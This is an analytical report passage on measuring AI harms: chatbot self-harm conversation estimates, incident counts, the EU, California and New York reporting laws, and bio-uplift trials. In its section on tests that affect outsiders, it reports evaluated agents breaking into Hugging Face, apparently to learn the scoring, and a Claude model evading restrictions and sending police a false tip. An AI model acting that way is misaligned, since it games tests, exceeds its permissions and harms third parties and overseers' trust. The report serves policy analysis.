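The estimate started with ChatGPT's weekly users. There were 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% were in the United States. Scaling up for other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to each week's US users gave about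 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI had also published test results on how its models handled difficult conversations about suicide. The team used these to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. Combining these shares with monthly conversation counts gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold while relevant ones tripled, so the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell to about 56% of its 2024 level.

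This method assumes that OpenAI's data applies to every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, which makes the assumption riskier for 2025. Google hadn't published comparable figures for Gemini. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who often use companion chatbots designed to be engaging and agreeable. Those chatbots may behave differently from OpenAI's models.

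The team also applied a statistic from October 2025 to conversations as far back as January 2024. The 0.15% multiplies both the harmful conversations and the relevant ones, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the change in the rate. That change depends only on OpenAI's test results, averaged with more weight on months with more users. The fall to 0.56 is evidence that OpenAI's newer models did better in OpenAI's own tests, but not an independent measurement of harm to users. The tests used challenging conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones.

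Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation that assumed the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both were rising, and a 32% probability that the trends were too flat to classify. The simulation treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the team had calculated one from the other. It also couldn't show whether OpenAI's results apply to other companies.

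### What each count can support

The raw entries help researchers find cases to study and show that journalists and contributors reported more events of this kind in 2025. The cleaned-up cases establish a minimum number of people who reportedly came to harm. Neither count can show whether chatbots became safer. Comparing them with the 4 million harmful conversations doesn't show how many deaths went unreported either, because a conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot responded badly, whatever the user did next, while most of the individual cases involve self-harm or death.

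If OpenAI's results hold for its competitors, the falling rate supports the claim that chatbots handled the average conversation better. But the same estimates imply 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024, and a crisis service deciding how many counsellors to hire needs to plan for the total. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that harm can grow while the rate falls, and warn that their classification should always appear alongside the underlying estimates. They add that a full assessment would subtract the harm that chatbots prevent, which requires a baseline for what users would have done without chatbots.

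The result also depends on comparing whole years. Most of the improvement came late in 2025, so the annual total combines a bad first seven months with a much better end to the year. The paper's inputs imply roughly 0.8 million harmful conversations in the last quarter of 2024 and fewer than 0.4 million in the last quarter of 2025, a fall of about half even though use had more than tripled. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but, on the same assumptions, was no longer rising by the end of 2025.

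Self-driving cars provide a stronger example of a falling rate, because companies must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. The same paper counts 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 distance is uncertain because the team extrapolated it from Waymo alone, whose share of the industry it estimated at 49% to 68%, but the rate falls at either end of that range.

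### Other denominators

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate an incident rate for advanced AI as a whole. Its contributors include insurers, who want a measure like deaths per mile driven. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and company figures such as banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, processed text and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose almost fourfold and the usage index nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When any one source was left out, the fall was between 69% and 89%.

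The result depends heavily on combining unlike measures. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. That may understate the improvement, since a company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it. But business spending, which grew 25-fold, is also a doubtful measure of opportunities for harm, because most recorded incidents involve consumers.

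The OECD uses another denominator, the total number of AI events in the news. It says on the monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". A conference talk on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose.

This comparison helps show whether more incidents are appearing because journalists are writing more about AI, but it doesn't measure risk per use. If coverage of AI companies' share prices doubled and nothing else changed, the incident share would fall even though no one was safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same approach to 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. A theme can lose share while the number of people it affects grows.

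### Incidents compared with company filings

Incident counts can also serve as the denominator in other measures. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues examined how often companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. US-listed companies must describe their significant risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged set, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings from both before and after the event.

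For half of those incidents, no company involved disclosed that type of risk in either filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The researchers conclude that the filings record risks to the company better than harms to the public, which fits the filings' purpose of informing investors.

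The 50% undisclosed share depends on how closely a warning has to match an incident. The team got that figure by sorting both into 24 types of risk. With seven broader categories, the share falls to 42%, and if a warning about any AI harm counts, it falls to 26%. The gap is substantial in all three cases, but a regulator quoting "half" would need to say which matching rule it used.

The undisclosed share fell from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so the overall figure of 50% describes the past decade better than current practice. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

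## Which AI events the law requires to be reported

Public databases rely mainly on news reports, and companies report very few of the incidents. The European Union, California and New York have begun to require some AI companies to report certain events to a government office. These laws cover far fewer kinds of event than the databases do, and they differ enough that the same death can be reportable in the European Union but not in California.

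### Four definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

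The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency patients, report to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after they become aware of an incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't address this separate duty. A voluntary code of practice adds detail for this second group, and its signatories also agree to look for incidents in media reports and public databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

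Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The postponed rules include the section that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is unclear which of those systems Article 73 covers before that date.

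California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
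- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply inside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which the model materially contributed. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some of the other categories to events that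 cause harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the 72 hours start when they have a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. A false alarm could therefore be counted in New York but not in California.

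H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would set up a voluntary programme covering "flaws". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve harm or malicious intent. The bill would create a national database of flaws, but for incidents it would only direct NIST, the standards agency, to work on definitions and consider a reporting process. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

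| Law or bill | Who must report | What qualifies | Indirect causes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm, even to one person | Included | No duty to publish in Article 73 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Injury or catastrophe from listed causes, or dangerous deception | "Material" contribution to a catastrophe | Anonymised summary, from 2027 |
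| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | The same | The same | Anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| H.R. 9333 | Nobody | A flaw, with or without harm | No harm needed | National database, access undecided |

California and New York both exempt individual reports from public-records requests. If California's first summary shows no incidents, it will mean only that developers reported none in four unusual categories.

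### One death under each law

Suppose a software company builds a hospital triage tool on a large developer's model. The tool ranks a man having a heart attack as non-urgent, a nurse follows the ranking, and the man dies in the waiting room.

In the EU, this is a serious incident even though the nurse made the final decision, because the definition includes indirect causes. Emergency triage is on the list of high-risk uses, so once those rules apply, the software company will have up to ten days to report the death. The model's developer may also have to tell the AI Office under Article 55. One death could then produce two reports to two authorities, and anyone adding up the totals would have to match the reports to avoid counting the death twice.

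In California and New York, nobody has to report it. Nobody stole the model's weights, the developer didn't lose control of it, and it didn't deceive the developer. Under H.R. 9333, the company could report the flaw if it wanted to. Changing the facts shows which part of each definition matters:

| Invented event | EU AI Act | California and New York | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient dies | Reportable | Not reportable | Voluntary |
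| The same fault kills 60 patients | Reportable | Not reportable | Voluntary |
| The nurse notices the error and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Voluntary |
| The company finds the fault before selling the tool | Not reportable | Not reportable | Voluntary |

Sixty deaths exceed the state laws' threshold of 50, but bad triage isn't one of the listed causes. The state laws therefore restrict reporting more by the kind of event than by its size. Article 73 would cover the 60 deaths but doesn't specify whether they count as one incident or 60. The error the nurse caught would count as a near harm in the AI Incident Database, but none of the three laws requires anyone to report it.

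### What a higher threshold did to crash counts

The US has changed its threshold for reporting crashes involving automated vehicles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report these crashes under its Standing General Order. The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and narrowed the requirement in two ways.

For driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They must still report crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving systems, companies previously reported even trivial damage, but they now have to report minor crashes only if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000.

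Reported self-driving crashes still nearly doubled in 2025 in the figures that Mengesha and colleagues compiled, while the rate per mile fell. Some of that fall could reflect minor crashes that companies no longer had to report, so the lower rate is weaker evidence of safer driving than it appears.

At the 2024 rate of about 9.4 crashes per million miles, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 crashes, or 740 more than companies reported. If 60% of those miles came after the amendment, the new threshold would have had to exclude about 70% of the crashes in that period from the reports to account for the whole fall in the crash rate. That is a large share, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the annual totals don't show how much of the fall came from the amendment and how much came from changes in the vehicles, the companies operating them and the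 cities they served.

A drop in crash reports after June 2025 could easily look like a safety improvement when only the towing rule had changed. A better comparison would use only crashes that were reportable both before and after the change, such as those with an airbag deployment. The comparison is even harder for driver assistance, because the order doesn't collect the miles driven with the system switched on.

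### When a test affects outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

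In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

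These events began as tests or internal work, but Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to take part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. By that definition, the break-in was a harmful incident, and the false tip was at least a near miss because it could have misdirected a murder investigation. "Test result" is a reasonable name for what a model does inside an evaluation, but not for its effects on outsiders.

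It is harder to say whether the break-in was reportable in California. Nothing suggests that it injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause might apply. The clause's exception for evaluations applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer. This one tested hacking skills, so the exception may not cover it. Even then, the break-in would be reportable only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false tip probably falls outside the clause because Claude misled the police, not Anthropic.

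A second federal bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would probably cover more of these events. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model tried to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The bill would exempt behaviour seen in an evaluation only if the developer showed that it arose solely from a test designed to elicit it, that the model wasn't in production use, and that the behaviour didn't indicate what the model would do in production.

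The bill also covers serious near misses, where only luck or a third party prevented harm. But the Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers, and might leave out a small one like Haiku. The seven days for reporting would start only when the developer knew of the event or reasonably believed it had happened, so slow detection could delay a report by months.

### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

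By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing beyond the AI Act's reach, according to the same article. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December.

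The exemption, in Article 2(8), covers "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The lawyers' argument is strongest for an unreleased model in an isolated test, because the exemption protects experiments on unfinished products. A developer could hardly look for dangerous behaviour if every discovery triggered all the law's duties.

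The case for the exemption is much weaker for a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the false tip. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, argues that the exemption also ends when a company deploys a model internally, although it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. On that reading, Anthropic couldn't rely on the exemption for actions during internal use. OpenAI's position would depend on whether it had already released the models behind the agents or deployed them internally.

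*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That may not settle the July case, because such testing means temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval. An agent breaking out of a supposedly isolated test doesn't closely fit that description.

Even if the Act applies, the event has to be serious enough to report. The false tip probably wasn't, unless it did serious harm that nobody has reported. The break-in is more likely to qualify, since signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission would therefore have to decide whether the Act covers the testing and whether the harm was serious, and a company could avoid the reporting duty by winning on either question.

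### How much should companies have to report?

The main arguments for narrow reporting duties are that they cost less and produce better reports. Under Article 73, a company must investigate each incident, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If companies reported every wrong answer from a chatbot, officials could miss the few reports that needed urgent action. Vague definitions add to the problem because a cautious company will report doubtful cases and a less cautious competitor will not.

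Liability is another reason to keep reporting duties narrow, and helps explain why companies share so little voluntarily. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a plaintiff must prove harm to win damages, and that a company may have to hand over its own record of harms in court. The companies that understand their failures best therefore have a strong reason not to write them down. Many collect user complaints and bug reports instead, without calling them incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

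McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they already have established ways to share information about software vulnerabilities and companies generally accept that this sharing benefits them too. Collecting reports of harm faces stronger political resistance because it looks more like gathering evidence for product-liability cases. Governments could add other safety incidents once they had the staff and experience. McGregor supports H.R. 9333 partly because its voluntary approach leaves room for this expansion.

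Starting with security incidents is sensible, but it would leave out many of the harms people worry about most. A security-first system could include the Hugging Face break-in but would miss the triage death and the cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm. McGregor asks governments to label the data explicitly as security incidents, which would at least stop readers from taking a low total as a sign that AI rarely harms anyone.

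The case for broad reporting duties is that serious events are too rare to learn much from. If a country recorded two deaths one year and four the next, the increase could easily be chance. A fall from 200 near misses to 100 would be much stronger evidence that something had changed, provided companies reported them equally well in both years. Near misses also give companies a chance to fix a fault before it kills someone. The same fault could kill a later patient, but none of the three laws would have required the software company to report what the nurse caught.

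Broad reporting works badly if companies expect to be punished for it. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems try to support both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer, to reduce the fear of reporting. It would also stop governments from using the information to regulate the company, except to deal with a security or safety risk or to enforce the reporting duty. These limits might produce more honest reports, but they would keep useful evidence from regulators and from people who were harmed.

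Separate channels avoid some of this conflict. Reporting could be compulsory and enforceable for a short list of serious harms, while a confidential voluntary system collected near misses and flaws. US aviation shows that the voluntary part can work on a large scale. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and cite an estimate that the aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

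## What misuse uplift estimates compare

Incident reports count harm that has happened or nearly happened. That is too late for a rare catastrophe such as a biological attack, so AI companies and outside researchers try to estimate in advance how much a model would help an attacker, which is called misuse uplift. Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they set them related tasks, such as ordinary laboratory work or writing a plan, and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

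### Differences and ratios

There are two common ways to express uplift:

*difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI*

*ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI*

In a hypothetical trial, 10 out of 1,000 people complete a task without AI and 30 out of 1,000 complete it with AI. The ratio is 3, so a newspaper could report that AI triples an amateur's chances. The difference is 2 percentage points, so the developer could reply that AI changed the result for only one person in 50. If AI raised the number of successes on an easier task from 600 to 800, the difference would be larger, at 20 points, but the ratio would be smaller, at 1.33.

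The difference is the better guide to expected harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. If 50 people a year attempted the first task, AI would add one success a year. The ratio is useful when nobody knows an attacker's real chance of success, but only if the ratio is the same outside the trial. It is unstable when few people succeed. If 3 people out of 50 succeed with AI and 1 out of 50 without, the ratio is 3, and a single extra success in the group without AI would halve it.

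### The choices behind a trial

The baseline greatly affects both measures. Suppose that 5% of people complete a task with no outside help, 20% with an internet search, 28% with existing AI models, and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 points compared with no help, 10 points compared with the internet and 2 points compared with existing models. The corresponding ratios are 6, 1.5 and 1.07. The comparison with the internet measures what AI adds to the web, and the comparison with existing models measures what this release adds to other AI.

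Results also depend on who takes part. A novice may need to learn what to do, while an expert may only save time. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and several concluded independently that it helps most with subjects the user knows least about. One cautioned that people may just miss its errors outside their own field.

A trial may cover only part of a task. In a hypothetical task with four independent steps, a novice with a 50% chance at each step has about a 6% chance of completing all four. If AI raises the chance at one step to 75%, a trial of that step shows an uplift of 25 points, while a trial of the whole task shows about 3. In both trials, the success rate with AI is 1.5 times the rate without it. If AI raises the chance to 75% at every step, the novice's chance of completing the whole task rises about fivefold, to about 32%, but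 a trial of any one step still gives a ratio of 1.5. If novices always fail at one step, even with AI, the uplift for the whole task is zero.

The endpoint, meaning the result that counts as success, can be a written plan or completed laboratory work. Plans are cheaper and safer to test, but someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out, as Anthropic says of its own planning trials.

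Time limits can make a gain in speed look like a gain in ability. Suppose everyone finishes a task in 10 hours with AI and 30 hours without it. If the limit is 16 hours, only the people with AI succeed, but if it is 40 hours, everyone succeeds and the uplift in success rate is zero. The shorter limit is the right choice only if a real attacker would have equally little time.

Uplift estimates also depend on how much training participants get in using the model. Some trials give them a few hours of instruction. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using language models. Results from such pairs show what a well-organised group might achieve, but they could overstate how much the model would help an amateur working alone.

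In most of these trials, researchers turn off the model's safeguards because an attacker might get around them. The result shows how much help the safeguards have to block, not how much an ordinary customer can get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. A single uplift figure can't describe both products, because Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

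Testing a model without safeguards doesn't guarantee an upper limit on uplift either. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, notes that the version without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. That version may also have made some worse errors of judgement than the released model.

Uplift estimates go out of date quickly, because a laboratory trial can take months to run and publish, and by then AI companies may have replaced the models it used.

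### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind at the time. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so some already knew the subject despite having little laboratory experience.

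The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests turned off. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet-only group. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

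Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be completion of three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Difference (points) | Ratio | P |
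|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, all participants | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 | 1.28 | 0.025 |

P is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the AI group if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. Only 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant difference in its main result. It also found none for any individual task in the analysis that included everyone.

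The result for cell culture, one of the core tasks, depends on which participants are counted. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them makes the AI group's advantage statistically significant. But people dropped out or missed sessions after random assignment, so those who stayed in the two groups may differ in ways other than AI access. The team also tested several tasks, which raises the chance that one would look significant by luck.

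The main ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The absolute difference, calculated from the same counts, has an interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large absolute gain on this endpoint, but poor evidence against a doubling of success.

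The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

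The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a planned test would give.

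The AI group also got further before failing. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group completed cell culture about six days earlier on average. The trial would have shown a clearer benefit from AI if its endpoint had been partial progress. The better endpoint depends on the threat. Partial progress causes no harm by itself, but a person who reaches a late step in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

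Hong and colleagues list several reasons not to treat the trial as a test of the worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real versions. They could also choose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks opened only after they had finished others, which makes the results for individual tasks harder to interpret. Unlike a determined attacker, they couldn't study outside the sessions. Newer models, or software built around them, might also help more.

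An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. It was too small to give a statistically significant result, but observing people at work helped identify points where controls might limit malicious use without blocking legitimate research.

### Trials that end with a written plan

Developers have mostly tested planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In July 2025 the institute found no such trial from the six other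 developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

OpenAI and the research institute RAND published trials in 2024, but Hong and colleagues note that these also tested text-based planning and information retrieval. The models used in those trials are long out of date.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders checked the protocols for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six participants had only the internet, 10 had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a human participant.

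Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than those of the internet-only group. The size of the improvement over Opus 4.6 depends on what is counted. Mythos Preview users made 35% fewer critical failures, but they cleared only 20% more of the 18 hurdles (13.7 compared with 11.4). Neither group produced a protocol without critical failures, so if that is the measure of success, the difference is zero and the ratio is undefined.

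Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable, because a single fatal error is enough to ruin a protocol. The average fell from 6.6 to 4.3, still well above that threshold, but the reduction could help someone who has an expert to correct the remaining failures.

### Why the results differ

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight benchmarks of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Four of the benchmarks also had results from experts with internet access but no AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

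| Trial | Participants | Baseline | Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Internet only | Computer-based tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | Opus 4.6 | Written protocol | 35% fewer critical failures |

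The first two trials appeared in the same month, and both compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between their results. Zhang and colleagues' 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, starts just above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task. The two teams calculated their intervals differently, so the comparison is rough, but a larger laboratory trial would probably not have found a fourfold benefit.

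The endpoint probably explains much of the gap. A novice given a correct answer can simply submit it in a computer-based task, but has to carry it out by hand in a laboratory. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study, even those with AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

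The materials requests also point to a second cause, the quality of the models. In one laboratory task, participants needed AI to analyse data and recommend materials, and it often gave wrong answers. Better models could fix that even if users' manual skills didn't improve. The laboratory result for mid-2025 models therefore can't show how much of the gap remains with late-2026 models. A new trial with the same tasks and current models would help separate the two causes.

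Users' limited skill may also lower results. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often beat novices using it, so the novices weren't getting the best answers available. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the agents averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who used the same model. An uplift trial that requires a human to write the answer may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get by letting an agent write it. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

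Small samples limit what anyone can conclude from the developers' trials. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results. Since the older model appeared better by one critical failure, the gap of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is not a precise measure of progress.

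### From results to risk thresholds

Some developers decide in advance which capabilities would require stronger protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel one.

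The decision also depends on where the burden of proof lies. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections under an earlier version of the policy. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, the model had advised novices better than its predecessors had. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds, although it had not shown that the model would.

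Under this rule, a company must act unless the evidence is reassuring. Hong and colleagues' trial, which included Opus 4, wouldn't have been reassuring enough for a company worried about a doubling of success, because the interval extends to 2.62. If the rule instead required proof of uplift, the company wouldn't have had to act on the same trial. Requiring reassurance makes sense when the possible harm is catastrophic and the safeguards impose fairly little burden. It becomes harder to defend as safeguards block more legitimate research.

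In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI questioned whether the evidence supported the Opus 4 decision. One problem was that developers also used benchmark scores as a proxy for uplift, and models had scored near the maximum on most public benchmarks.

Anthropic has since changed the wording of CB-2. The older version covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this because they made researchers more productive in general. It argued this wasn't the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the policy.

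ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the new version requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an "updated threshold". The revision is well justified, because a threshold that any useful research tool crosses can't identify the dangerous ones, but it also made a practical difference. In its account of the later Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it didn't reach CB-2. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach under a literal reading of the old wording.

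### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

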